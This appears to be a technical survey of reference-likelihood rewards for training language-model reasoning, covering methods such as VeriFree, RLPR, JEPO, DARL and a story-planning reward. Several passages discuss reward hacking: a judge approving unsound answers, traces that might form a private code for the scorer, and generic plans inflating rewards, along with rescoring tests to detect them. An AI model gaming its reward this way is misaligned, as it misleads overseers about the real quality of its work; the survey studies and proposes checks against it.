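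A reference-likelihood reward differs from a self-confidence reward because it uses the correct answer. If a policy becomes certain of "fraud" when that answer is wrong, its confidence reward rises and its reference-likelihood reward falls. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes an audit for training with a judge that, unlike a reference-likelihood reward, sees no reference answer. The auditor uses a hidden set of correct answers to compare the judge's approval rate with true accuracy, and a growing gap reveals reward hacking.

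The reference determines which answer earns the reward, but the scoring model determines how probable that answer is after each trace, so the probability can rise without a matching improvement in accuracy. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, log-probability rewards produced success rates comparable to or better than those from right-or-wrong rewards, but much lower perplexity on the reference answers. Some of that extra likelihood may come from learning how the reference answers are worded or from more cautious probabilities.

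### Rescoring with an unrelated model

The remaining worry is that phrases in the trace could become a private code for particular answers. For example, a policy might write "consider the general case" whenever it predicts that the answer is 64, and the scorer might learn the association. A current scorer could learn such a code together with the policy, a lagged copy could learn it later, and a frozen scorer could respond only to associations it already had. No training study discussed so far has found such a code. The incentive to develop one is also limited when the scorer sees the question, because a policy that can work out the answer without written reasoning doesn't need a code to give that answer a high likelihood.

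The test that would settle this is to have an unrelated model rescore the traces. The experimenters would collect traces from before and after training on the same held-out questions, and score both sets with the starting model, the trained model and a model from another family. The results might look like this, in average log-probability of the reference answer:

| Scorer | Traces from before training | Traces from after training |
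|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −2.0 | −1.6 |
| Trained model | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| Unrelated model | −2.2 | −1.8 |

The policy's own score rises by 1.2 nats, from −2.0 to −0.8. Half of that gain appears when the trained model scores the old traces, so it comes from changes in the scorer. Running the test on the training questions too would show how much of that half comes from memorizing particular answers. The new traces add 0.6 nats for the trained model and 0.4 for the unrelated one, so much of their benefit carries over to a model that didn't write them. If the unrelated model's score had stayed at −2.2, the new traces would probably be helping only the model that wrote them.

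Viteri and colleagues have done part of this test. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K and gave its traces from throughout training to Mistral, Phi-3.5 and GPT-2. On average over three training runs, the reference answers became more predictable for all three models as Llama's own reward rose. Viteri and colleagues argue that GPT-2 is too weak to decode a sophisticated hidden code, and that the KL penalty towards the original model also discourages one. This is good evidence against a private code in that experiment, but their method hides the question from the scorer, so the result may not carry over to VeriFree, RLPR or NOVER.

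Rescoring takes much less compute than training because it needs only one forward pass per trace for each scoring model. It can't detect every kind of gaming, because a trace that simply states the answer makes that answer more likely under any model. The experimenters should therefore also score each trace up to the point where it first states an answer. They should use several unrelated scoring models, since a weak one might fail to follow a sound argument.

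## Long reference answers and the shrinking of reasoning

Most of the training results so far come from questions with short reference answers. A proof or a detailed reply may run to hundreds of tokens, and such answers are the hardest to check with a program. When researchers train on them with likelihood rewards, the policy often learns to write the answer without reasoning first.

The main evidence comes from *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, in which Ariel Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared seven training methods on two instruction-tuned models of 3 billion parameters, one from Llama 3.2 and one from Qwen2.5. Two of the four datasets, MATH and DeepScaleR, contain mathematics problems with short answers. The other two are NuminaProof, with about 50,000 proofs, and Alpaca, with about 50,000 general instructions and mostly long responses.

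The first method is supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers without any reasoning. The second is reinforcement learning with a binary reward for an exact match. The other five reward the likelihood of the reference answer, measured as a product of token probabilities (as in VeriFree), a mean token probability (as in RLPR), a total log-probability, a log-probability per token, or JEPO's multi-sample bound. All five also train the policy to write the reference answer after each trace, which RLPR itself doesn't do.

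### Short answers

The table shows the Qwen model's results on MATH. JEPO is missing because Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran it only with smaller groups of traces.

| Training | Accuracy, most probable answer | Accuracy, sampled answer | Perplexity of the reference | Trace length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 16.6 | 8.92 | 222 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.3 | 12.0 | 1.99 | 5 |
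| Binary reward | 55.9 | 55.4 | 8.25 | 452 |
| Probability | 56.5 | 53.3 | 5.85 | 429 |
| Mean probability | 57.4 | 47.3 | 1.97 | 420 |
| Log-probability, total | 56.8 | 44.2 | 1.55 | 381 |
| Log-probability, per token | 56.1 | 42.5 | 1.64 | 372 |

All the rewards lead to similar accuracy when the model gives its most probable answer. When it samples an answer instead, the log-probability rewards lead to much lower accuracy than the binary reward. They also lead to far better perplexity.

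Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain both differences by how the models handle uncertainty. Suppose a trace leaves two possible answers, and the first is right 60% of the time. The average probability reward is highest if the policy puts all its probability on the first answer, while the average log-probability reward is highest if it gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. Both policies are right 60% of the time with their most probable answer, but the second is right only 52% of the time when it samples ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). The second policy's perplexity is 1.96, compared with 6.35 for a policy that gives the first answer a probability of 0.99. Caution can therefore improve perplexity a lot without any better reasoning.

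### Long answers

The long-answer comparison uses only the perplexity of held-out reference answers, and nobody graded the answers the models wrote. The table shows results for the Llama model on proofs and the Qwen model on general instructions.

| Training | Proofs: perplexity | Proofs: trace length | Instructions: perplexity | Instructions: trace length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474.0 | 4.04 | 83.7 |
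| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.04 | 5.0 | 2.44 | 5.0 |
| Probability | 3.62 | 469.6 | 3.66 | 16.6 |
| Mean probability | 3.05 | 9.1 | 2.46 | 15.2 |
| Log-probability, total | 3.04 | 9.1 | 2.44 | 16.7 |
| Log-probability, per token | 3.06 | 9.0 | 2.44 | 14.3 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34.1 | 2.45 | 16.6 |

The log-probability rewards match supervised fine-tuning, and the mean-probability reward nearly does. But the reasoning traces have almost disappeared. A trace of 9.1 tokens has about four tokens of text, because the lengths include five tokens of formatting. Without reasoning, these methods amount to supervised fine-tuning.

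Equal perplexity doesn't mean the models would write equally good proofs. On DeepScaleR, the binary reward raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 14.0% to 38.3% while the perplexity of the reference answers rose from 13.1 to 34.9. When Tang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on Numina with a checker, accuracy also improved but the likelihood of the reference answers did not.

The probability reward fails on proofs because the likelihood of a long text is practically zero. Before training, the Llama model assigned the proofs an average log-probability of −1.29 per token. For a 300-token proof, the total is about −386, which is a likelihood of around $10^{-168}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds such a number to zero. Even with exact arithmetic, the update would be negligible because the likelihood multiplies both terms of VeriFree's gradient.

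A better trace might raise the log-probability from −386 to −380 and make the proof 400 times as likely. The probability reward would still be about $10^{-165}$, while the log-probability reward would rise by 6. For this reason, Yang and colleagues also consider log-probabilities more practical for long references. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, could restore the scale if the program avoided rounding the rewards to zero. But the best trace in each group would then get nearly all the credit, even if it were only slightly better than the others.

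The probability reward did change the models trained on general instructions, probably because the few short responses in that dataset supplied most of the signal. The Qwen model's perplexity improved from 4.04 to 3.66, but the Llama model's worsened from 3.85 to 4.84.

### Why the traces shrink

Training a model on short answers with log-probability rewards also shortens its traces at first, but they later recover, whereas traces for proofs never do. To find out why, Kwiatkowski and colleagues had the untrained Llama model write 1,000 traces for each of 100 questions and measured how trace length correlated with the reward.

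For proofs, longer traces tended to give the reference a lower log-probability than shorter traces for the same question. Pooling all the questions hid this pattern and gave a very weak positive correlation between length and log-probability. The within-question correlation matters more, because the group baseline compares traces for the same question. On MATH, this correlation was negative for log-probability but slightly positive for probability, which fits the finding that only the log-probability rewards shortened the traces there.

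Yu and colleagues report that RLPR's mean-probability reward has almost no correlation with response length. The rank correlation within a question averaged −0.06 and was statistically significant for only 8% of questions. However, with only eight responses per question, a correlation had to exceed about 0.7 to count as significant, so the test could easily have missed moderate correlations. The questions also had mostly short answers, and the responses came from a model that had already learned to reason. The result is therefore compatible with the Meta comparison, where the mean-probability reward shortened traces on proofs as much as the log-probability rewards did.

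The untrained model also predicted the reference answer better directly after the question than after one of its own traces. A trace can make the reference answer less likely even if it contains useful reasoning. Suppose a 300-token reference has one hard token, which depends on the reasoning, and 299 easy ones. The trace raises the probability of the hard token from 0.05 to 0.55, but its style or vocabulary lowers the probability of each easy token from 0.95 to 0.94. The total log-probability falls by 0.77 nats and the mean probability falls by 0.008, so both rewards would be higher without the trace.

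A long reference also contains much of its own reasoning, and the scorer predicts each token from all the earlier ones. If a proof that $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational begins by assuming that $\sqrt{2} = p/q$ in lowest terms, the scorer can predict $p^2 = 2q^2$ without a trace. A trace can help mainly where the proof introduces a new idea, and it lowers the reference's likelihood if it develops a different valid proof.

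Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that a long answer gives the model time to reason inside its network as it writes, without a separate trace. They propose testing this on datasets whose answers range from short to long. They also consider whether long traces take longer to train because it is harder to work out which of many tokens helped. But this second explanation doesn't account for why probability rewards leave the traces long on short-answer questions, and if it is right, forcing the model to keep reasoning should eventually help.

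### Forcing the model to keep reasoning

They tried three ways of doing that. The first was a stronger KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. The second was a penalty for every token by which a trace fell short of a minimum length of 100, 150, 300 or 500 tokens. They chose the size of this penalty to roughly cancel what the policy had gained by shortening its traces. Both methods kept the traces longer but made the reference answers less likely.

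The third method was a warm start. The untrained model wrote a fixed set of traces, and supervised fine-tuning then taught it to write the reference answers after them, without training it on the traces themselves. This got the model used to having a trace before its answer. In the reinforcement learning that followed, traces settled at 100 to 200 tokens instead of about five. Perplexity was close to that of supervised fine-tuning with the same amount of compute but no better, so the traces no longer did harm, but there was no sign that they helped.

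### JEPO's results on proofs

Tang and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained Llama 3.1 models on proofs from the same source, and JEPO gave held-out proofs a higher likelihood than supervised fine-tuning did. It was ahead after the same number of passes through the data and also at the end of training. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Tang and colleagues | Kwiatkowski and colleagues |
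|---|---|---|
| Model size | 8 and 70 billion | 3 billion |
| Questions per update | 128 (8B) or 64 (70B) | 8 |
| Traces per question | 4 | 4 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000004 | 0.00001 |
| JEPO compared with fine-tuning | Better | About the same |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues add that the JEPO runs were about ten times as long as theirs, and that JEPO may need this much compute to work on long answers. Those runs also used much larger models, which may matter just as much.

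It's less clear that JEPO's advantage came from better reasoning. Much of the improvement came from the supervised term, which trains the policy to write the reference proof after each trace. With the 70-billion-parameter model, reducing this term's weight to 0.01 made progress much slower, and without the term the likelihood levelled off at a worse value. JEPO also uses more compute per pass through the data, because the policy writes four traces for each proof and trains on the proof after each one.

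As Tang and colleagues point out, the changing traces also make the training more varied. That variety could reduce overfitting even if the traces contained no useful ideas. A control experiment could test this by keeping the supervised term but sampling fresh traces from the untrained model throughout. If it did as well as JEPO, variety would be the more likely explanation. The published results on proofs don't include the length of the traces or the quality of any proofs the models wrote.

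Tang and colleagues also found that JEPO worked poorly on proofs when they divided the log-probability by the length of the reference. The bound's formula suggests that this is because the division makes the weights of better and worse traces nearly equal. If two traces give a 300-token proof log-probabilities of −386 and −380, the better one accounts for 99.8% of their combined likelihood and gets nearly all the weight in the supervised term. After division by 300, the values are −1.287 and −1.267, and the better trace's share falls to 50.5%. The policy would then learn to write the proof after the worse trace almost as much as after the better one.

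### Rewarding progress on hard tokens

To preserve reasoning, *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) weights each reference token by how hard it is to predict without a trace. In the best version, the weight is the negative log of the token's probability with no trace, and the reward is the weighted sum of the token probabilities after the trace. In the 300-token example, the hard token gets a weight of 3.00 and each easy one 0.05. Adding the trace then raises the reward by 1.34, whereas it lowered both the mean probability and the log-probability. Unlike DRO's weights, which depend on how much a token's probability varies between traces, these weights can be computed from a single pass without any reasoning.

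Wang and colleagues trained three base models on 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from the data behind *Tulu 3*. With the mean-probability reward, the Llama models' traces quickly became short and repetitive, and a language-model judge rated them poorly. With the new weights, the traces stayed long and their quality stayed steady or improved. The table shows average scores on nine tests, for which Wang and colleagues used their own versions of the earlier methods.

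| Training | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Mistral (7B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.4 | 40.0 | 46.0 |
| Log-probability (JEPO) | 34.1 | 37.6 | 49.0 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 35.2 | 45.1 | 48.1 |
| Mean probability (RLPR) | 35.7 | 43.7 | 50.8 |
| Weighted by difficulty | 39.9 | 46.3 | 56.2 |

The published averages for the Llama models don't match the nine individual scores. For the 8-billion-parameter model, those scores average 54.5 with the new weights and 43.3 with supervised fine-tuning, so the lead is 11.2 points instead of the published 10.2. Nearly half of that lead comes from GSM8K, where the fine-tuned model scored 29.0% and the new method 76.0%.

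These results show that reasoning can survive training on general data and improve performance on other tests, but most of those tests have short answers, so we can't conclude that reasoning improves long ones. The closest evidence is Wang and colleagues' analysis of individual reference tokens. A second version of the weights, based on the inverse of the token's probability, made the hardest tokens up to 15% more likely than supervised fine-tuning did. The gain is modest, but it is on the tokens where reasoning should matter most.

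### Traces that don't affect the reward

Reasoning can disappear even when answers are short and the reward doesn't use likelihood. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) used ordinary outcome rewards to train models to assign labels that depend on judgement. After about 70 training steps, the traces shrank towards nothing, because guessing the label directly earned at least as much reward. A training change meant to preserve the reasoning helped Mistral-7B but not Qwen2.5. Long references may therefore be one case of a wider problem, in which training removes reasoning that doesn't increase the reward.

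The opposite problem can occur on questions with short answers, where traces may become so long that their rewards are too similar to distinguish them. Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration*, found that as traces get longer, the reference likelihoods after right and wrong traces move closer together and the rewards within a group vary less. Harder questions may explain part of this, since they tend to produce both longer traces and more groups in which every trace fails.

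They also offer a proof that likelihoods converge for long traces of similar length, but it assumes much of its conclusion. For two traces of equal length, it assumes that the difference between their log-likelihoods vanishes, so the measurements are better evidence than the theorem.

Their remedy shortens the reasoning. When all the traces in a group are long and their rewards are nearly equal, the longer ones lose some reward. The method also skips more of the questions whose answers the model is unsure of before it reasons. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, it averaged 58.0 on seven tests, compared with 56.2 for RLPR. After 320 training steps, it had generated 62% fewer tokens. Applying the length penalty from the start of training lowered accuracy on TheoremQA by 8.6 points, so the method delays the penalty to give the policy time to learn to reason. Even then, the score on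 GPQA-Diamond fell from 43.4 to 40.7. Kao and colleagues suggest this may be because hard questions need the longer reasoning that the method discourages.

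## Questions with many acceptable answers, and creative writing

Reference likelihood compares every trace with one stored answer, but many questions have more than one good answer. Suppose a question asks for a prime number between 20 and 30, and the reference answer is 23. The policy writes four traces:

| Answer the trace leads to | Correct? | Likelihood of "23" | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
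| 23 | Yes | 0.95 | +1 |
| 23 | Yes | 0.95 | +1 |
| 29 | Yes | 0.02 | −1 |
| 27 | No | 0.02 | −1 |

Training penalizes the sound trace that ends in 29 as much as the unsound one that ends in 27. An exact-match checker would also reject both answers, but a program that tests whether a number is prime would accept 29 and reject 27.

The lasting harm depends on how the dataset's creators chose the references. If similar questions have 23 as the reference half the time and 29 the other half, a policy that always finds one of the primes gets an average likelihood of about 0.49, while one that settles on 27 gets 0.02. Sound reasoning still gets a higher reward on average, though the reward is noisy. If the reference is always the smallest prime, the policy learns that convention and stops answering 29.

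The problem is milder when the acceptable answers differ only in wording, such as "breach of contract" and "contract breach". It is more severe when a task has no correct answer, such as writing the next chapter of a novel. Responses can then only be better or worse, and Yang and colleagues note that how good a response is may depend on context and preferences.

### Training on sets of equivalent answers

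In the VeriFree paper, Zhou and colleagues tested whether adding other wordings of the reference answer helps. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-12k, a set of competition problems, using a rule-based verifier. They then had this model answer the same problems many times and kept every answer the verifier accepted, which gave each problem a set of equivalent references. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with VeriFree, once on the original data and once on the extended data. The extended data improved results only slightly on four mathematics tests.

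Zhou and colleagues conclude that one reference provides enough signal even when several answers are valid. Their test supports this for different wordings of the same answer, but a mathematical answer usually has only a few common forms. Questions with several different correct answers would be a harder test.

### Conditional Expectation Reward

Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, give credit to reworded answers without a list of equivalents. They let the policy write its own answer $y$, then compute how likely the reference is after the kinds of trace that lead to $y$:

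$$\rho(y, y^*) = \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y)}\left[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z')\right]$$

The average runs over traces $z'$ that the policy might have written, given that it ended with $y$. The program estimates it from $M$ traces that the policy has already sampled for the question:

$$\rho(y, y^*) \approx \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z_j)\,\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z_j)}$$

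This is a weighted average of the reference likelihoods, in which a trace counts more if it makes $y$ likely. For example, three traces for the contract question might give these probabilities:

| | "breach of contract" (reference) | "contract breach" | "fraud" |
|---|---|---|---|
| After trace 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| After trace 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| After trace 3 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Reward for giving this answer | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.06 |

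The two wordings get almost the same reward because the same traces lead to both. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, the question is whether quantum physics is deterministic and the reference is "No". The policy's 16 answers included ten different wordings of "no", and all ten earned a positive reward.

The method doesn't help when a question has several correct answers, because different traces lead to them. With the likelihoods from the first example, a trace that leads to 23 would get a reward of 0.93 and one that leads to 29 only 0.04, even if both answers were correct.

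It can also reward a wrong answer if the policy gives both that answer and the right one substantial probability. For a counting problem whose answer is 14, the answers 14, 13 and 94 earned 0.752, 0.313 and 0.00004. Xiao and colleagues describe this as credit for being numerically close, but a count that is off by one is still wrong. The formula rewards 13 because some traces made both 13 and 14 likely, and it never compares the two numbers.

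Xiao and colleagues prove that the average reward over all the policy's answers equals the probability of an exact match. Drawing an answer and then a trace that could have produced it is equivalent to drawing a trace in the usual way, so the average is the same as VeriFree's. The method therefore shifts reward from exact matches to other answers without raising the average. It still trains the policy differently from VeriFree, because its gradient holds the reward fixed even though the reward depends on the policy's weights. If the gradient included that dependence, it would equal the exact-match gradient on average.

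They trained Qwen3 base models on either 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics or 7,500 competition mathematics problems. The table shows average scores on four mathematics tests and two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA.

| Reward | General questions (4B) | General questions (8B) | Mathematics (4B) | Mathematics (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 30.8 | 38.9 | 30.8 | 38.9 |
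| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 | 40.5 | 44.7 |
| Rule-based verifier | 47.6 | 51.7 | 47.7 | 51.1 |
| Model verifier | 47.7 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 50.3 |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 | 45.5 | 48.5 |
| Conditional Expectation Reward | 48.7 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 50.8 |
| Average of that reward and the rules | 49.0 | 52.5 | 48.2 | 51.4 |

The mathematics results are the best evidence that it matters to credit answers other than the reference. Exact matching scored 6 to 7 points below rule-based checking, and the new reward recovered nearly all of that difference without equivalence rules. On general questions, its lead over the model verifier was only 1.0 and 0.5 points. Some of its advantage over exact matching may come from graded rewards on questions where no answer matches exactly. The tests have one right answer per question, so they can't show whether a policy learned to give other correct answers.

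The reward takes more computation than the alternatives. With 16 traces per estimate, training the 4-billion-parameter model on general questions took 67.4 hours on four GPUs, compared with 57.5 hours for the model verifier. Using four traces shortened training to 55.6 hours but lowered the average score to 48.0.

### A bonus for departing from the reference

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, add a bonus to RLPR's reward for answers that differ from the reference. Let $r(y)$ be the average token probability of answer $y$ after the trace. They first measure how much less likely the policy's own answer is than the reference:

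$$\Delta = \max(0,\; r(y^*) - r(y))$$

The full reward, with their default settings, is

$$R = 0.99\, r(y^*) + 0.01\,\Delta \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\Delta \leq r(y^*)/10\}$$

The idea is that if a trace makes the reference likely and the policy's answer only slightly less likely, the two answers probably agree. The bonus disappears when $\Delta$ passes a limit, which is looser when the model is more confident in the reference.

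This doesn't help with the prime numbers either. After the trace that leads to 29, the policy's answer is far more likely than the reference, so $\Delta$ is zero. The bonus also can't exceed a thousandth of the reference's score, so if that score is 0.80, it adds at most 0.0008. GRPO can magnify such a small difference, but only when the rewards in a group are otherwise nearly equal.

Even so, the reported gains are large. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, DARL averaged 51.3 on six reasoning tests, compared with 50.0 for RLPR. On seven tests of logic, programming and writing, it averaged 46.5 against 37.0. The ablation suggests that much of the second gain has another cause:

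| Test | RLPR, main comparison | DARL with the bonus removed | DARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoLogi (logic puzzles in English) | 31.9 | 42.4 | 43.9 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 59.1 | 67.7 | 73.2 |
| WritingBench | 67.5 | 67.5 | 70.9 |

Without the bonus, DARL's formula reduces to RLPR's reward. Yet the DARL run without the bonus scored about 10 points above the published RLPR result on the logic puzzles and 9 points above it on programming, so the two runs must have differed in some other way. The bonus added 1.5 points on logic and 5.5 on programming, and the programming gain amounts to nine of HumanEval+'s 164 problems. The effect of the bonus varies irregularly with its weight. Weights of 0, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 gave averages of 59.2, 62.6, 60.2 and 61.3 on these three tests.

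WritingBench is the most relevant test here, and the bonus accounts for all of the 3.4-point gain on it. A 7-billion-parameter critic model assigns the scores. The standard instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters scored 80.7, well above DARL's 70.9. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, DARL scored 71.6 and RLPR scored 53.5. The Llama model's published score before training is 66.3, but five of the seven scores in its row of the results table are identical to those of General Reasoner, a Qwen model, so one of the two rows probably contains a copying error.

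To measure diversity directly, Huang and colleagues also had another model reword the reference answers. They checked 2,000 of the rewordings by hand and found all of them valid. During training, DARL gave both the original references and the rewordings a higher likelihood than RLPR did. This shows greater tolerance of different wordings, but the test did not cover different correct answers.

### Wrong references

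A reference can also be wrong. In VeriFree's experiments, a large model removed noisy examples before training, so the results don't show how quickly accuracy falls as references get worse. The formulas suggest that scattered errors and consistent errors have different effects.

Suppose a misprint changes the reference answer to the coat question from 64 to 46, and the policy gives 46 a very low likelihood after every trace. Under VeriFree, the policy would learn almost nothing from the question. Under GRPO, it would get full-size updates from meaningless differences between tiny likelihoods, unless a filter dropped the question. Under LaTRO, it would learn to write "46" after any trace.

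A consistent error is worse because the policy can learn to reproduce it. If many reference answers come from the common mistake of subtracting 20 dollars twice, some traces will already lead to "60". VeriFree would then give those traces large rewards and train the policy to make the same mistake.

### Predicting the next chapter of a novel

In creative writing, the reference is one good text among many possible ones. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, nevertheless use real novels as references. They call their reward VR-CLI (verifiable rewards via completion likelihood improvement), and it works as follows:

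1. The policy reads a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the chapters so far, notes on three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one.
2. It reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan for the next chapter.
3. A frozen copy of the starting model, called the generator, computes the perplexity of the real next chapter, once with the plan and once without it.
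4. The program turns the percentage improvement in perplexity into a reward, and GRPO updates only the policy.

With $p$ for the plan and $y^*$ for the real chapter, the improvement is

$$I = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y^* \mid x, p)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y^* \mid x)}\right)$$

The reward is 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 from 0.05% to 1%, 0.9 from 1% to 2%, and 1 above that. A 2% improvement is a likelihood gain of 0.02 nats per token, which adds up to about 50 nats over an average chapter of 2,500 tokens. The low first threshold gave the policy something to learn from early in training, when the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's plans made perplexity slightly worse on average.

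The baseline also matters because the perplexity without a plan determines which plans pass each threshold. In plain GRPO, dividing a question's rewards by a constant like this would have no effect. A plan that makes the chapter harder to predict gets a reward of zero, the same as an empty plan.

Gurung and Lapata used 30 novels, with 22 for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing, which gave 1,004 training chapters and 181 test chapters. They chose recent books because the models were unlikely to have seen them. The policy and generator were both Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion parameters in the main experiments and 3 billion in a smaller set of experiments.

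Only the plan reaches the generator, so the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning before the plan. In one published trace, the untrained model fills its reasoning with placeholder text copied from the prompt, such as "source A says X", and then gives a usable plan. The plan improved perplexity by 1.5%, which would earn a reward of 0.9.

### What readers preferred

Gurung and Lapata had the generator write chapters from the plans and asked people who work in creative writing to compare them in pairs. They chose five chapters from each test book, which gave 20 comparisons for each pair of methods, with one reader per comparison. The published percentages for overall preference at 7 billion parameters correspond to these counts:

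| Trained plans compared with | Preferred the trained plans | Preferred the alternative | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Plans from the untrained model | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| A generator fine-tuned on real chapters | 18 | 2 | 0 |

The paper's headline figures of 76.5%, 64.7% and 90.0% exclude ties. The fine-tuned generator was a weak opponent because it overfitted the small dataset and repeated itself. Only the comparison with untrained plans tests the reward, and it is inconclusive because a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would occur about a third of the time if readers had no preference.

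Readers also agreed only modestly with one another. When three people judged the same 20 pairs in a preliminary test, their agreement was 0.21 on overall quality and 0.06 on language use, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Compared with no plan, the trained plans did best on creativity, with 13 wins and 3 losses, and worst on characters, with 7 wins and 8 losses. With a 3-billion-parameter model, they had only 9 wins and 8 losses overall against no plan.

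Training improved perplexity in every genre:

| Genre | Improvement with untrained plans (%) | Improvement with trained plans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 0.68 | 1.68 |
| Fantasy | 0.50 | 1.11 |
| Romance | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| Historical | −0.33 | 0.60 |

The human judgements for each genre are too few to confirm this pattern. Readers preferred the trained plans to no plan in all five science fiction comparisons, but these came from a single book. In fantasy, the trained plans won four comparisons, lost four and tied two.

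Readers tended to prefer the chapters whose plans improved perplexity more, which is the result most relevant to the reward. Across 60 comparisons, the rank correlation between the improvement and readers' preferences was 0.33. That is unlikely to be chance, but it leaves most of the variation in preferences unexplained.

### Generic writing advice

A plan can also help the generator by describing what chapters are usually like. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) found in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* that training with VR-CLI often led the policy to write generic advice. In one such plan, the policy repeatedly wrote that the chapter was important and would leave the reader eager to know what happens next.

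They changed the reward by subtracting half the improvement that the same plan gives to a random chapter $c$ from a different book:

$$R = I(y^*, p) - 0.5\, I(c, p)$$

If a generic plan improves both chapters by 1%, its reward falls from 1 to 0.5, while a specific plan that improves only the real chapter keeps its full reward. IG-Search uses random documents for a similar purpose. Every plan in a group is scored against the same random chapter, so none benefits from an easier comparison.

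The new reward made the plans more varied. The ratio of distinct words to total words rose from 0.046 to 0.136 in the plans, and from 0.072 to 0.087 in the reasoning. In the published example, the new plan has an officer tell a character that someone has accused her of involvement in a disappearance, and she responds with defensive sarcasm. In a comparison by Gurung and colleagues, readers preferred chapters based on plans from trained models to those from the untrained model. But the readers didn't compare chapters produced with the new reward to chapters produced with the original one, so the evidence that the new reward improves the writing itself is indirect.

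Unlike the traces for long proofs, the reasoning also remained substantial after training, averaging 721 tokens compared with 832 before. A likely reason is that the generator can benefit only from what the plan contains, so a policy that left the plan empty would receive no reward.

### Anticipating one author

Critics can object that such a reward teaches a model to predict one author's choices. If two plans would lead to equally good chapters, the plan closer to the author's choice earns the reward and the other may earn nothing, like the trace that found 29. Over many books, training would favour the choices authors make most often, which could make stories more predictable. Training did make the reasoning repeat more of the story information. The share of its three-word sequences that were absent from that information fell from 61% to 30%, though some of this repetition is citation that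 the prompt asks for.

A plan can help predict a chapter without being the only good plan. Much of a useful plan would suit any good continuation, such as keeping a character's motives consistent or following up on an earlier threat. Gurung and Lapata also tested on books by authors who were not in the training set, and their generator never trained on the chapters, so the policy can't have raised its test scores by memorizing those authors' habits.

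The objection is weaker in their setup than it would be elsewhere. The policy receives a synopsis of the next chapter and a sketch of the whole book's story, so few rival plots remain, and it mainly adds detail to an existing plot. A model that had to invent the plot itself would lose reward whenever it produced a good idea that differed from the author's.

A direct test would be to have several writers continue the same story from the same synopsis. If a policy trained on published chapters produced plans that also made the other writers' chapters easier to predict, it would have learned something more general than one author's choices. Imitation may still be a reasonable goal for models of this size. In Gurung and Lapata's early experiments, readers almost always preferred the real chapter to the generated ones, so a plan that moves the model towards the author's choices probably improves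 its writing. The objection would matter more for a model that could write chapters as good as the author's.

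## Whether reference likelihood extends oversight to tasks without checkers

People supervising a model on work they can't easily check, such as a diagnosis or a legal opinion, need other evidence that it is good. Reference likelihood uses the answer of someone who has already dealt with the same question. In the optimistic view, textbooks, court records and question-and-answer sites hold many such answers. There is no judge for the policy to exploit, and a program can give credit after every step of a trace. Yu and colleagues add that building verifiers for particular fields takes a lot of manual engineering, while their reward involves only the model itself.

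Sceptics reply that people must now write answers instead of judging them. Writing is often harder, since an editor can reject a bad chapter without being able to write a good one. The reward gives no signal when nobody can write the answer, which is when supervisors most need help. But one reference can score thousands of traces for the same question, whereas a human judge would have to read each one.

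### Cost, independence and validity

In their August 2026 survey of training with less human supervision, Yang and colleagues conclude that a reward's cost, independence and validity are distinct and need to be evaluated separately. Cost is what it takes to obtain the reward, independence is how much of the evidence comes from outside the policy, and validity is whether a high reward means the model did what its designers wanted.

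| Reward | Cost | Independence | Main threat to validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own confidence | Very low | None | Confident mistakes |
| Reference likelihood | Low per trace, plus one answer per question | The reference is external, but the scorer is often the policy | Unsound traces that predict the reference, and good answers that differ from it |
| Rubric and judge | Judging each output, plus writing the criteria | High if the judge is a separate model | Missing criteria and a judge that the policy can fool |
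| Running a program's tests | Low per output, plus writing the tests | High | Incomplete tests |

Reference likelihood clearly costs less than a human judge. It is also more independent of the policy than self-confidence is, but only because it uses a reference answer. Yang and colleagues warn that as a reward becomes less independent of the policy, the gains depend more on the starting model and the choice of tasks.

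### Where references come from

| Source | Supervision it adds | Error it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Knowledge of what a good answer contains | Experts' mistakes, and their choice among good answers |
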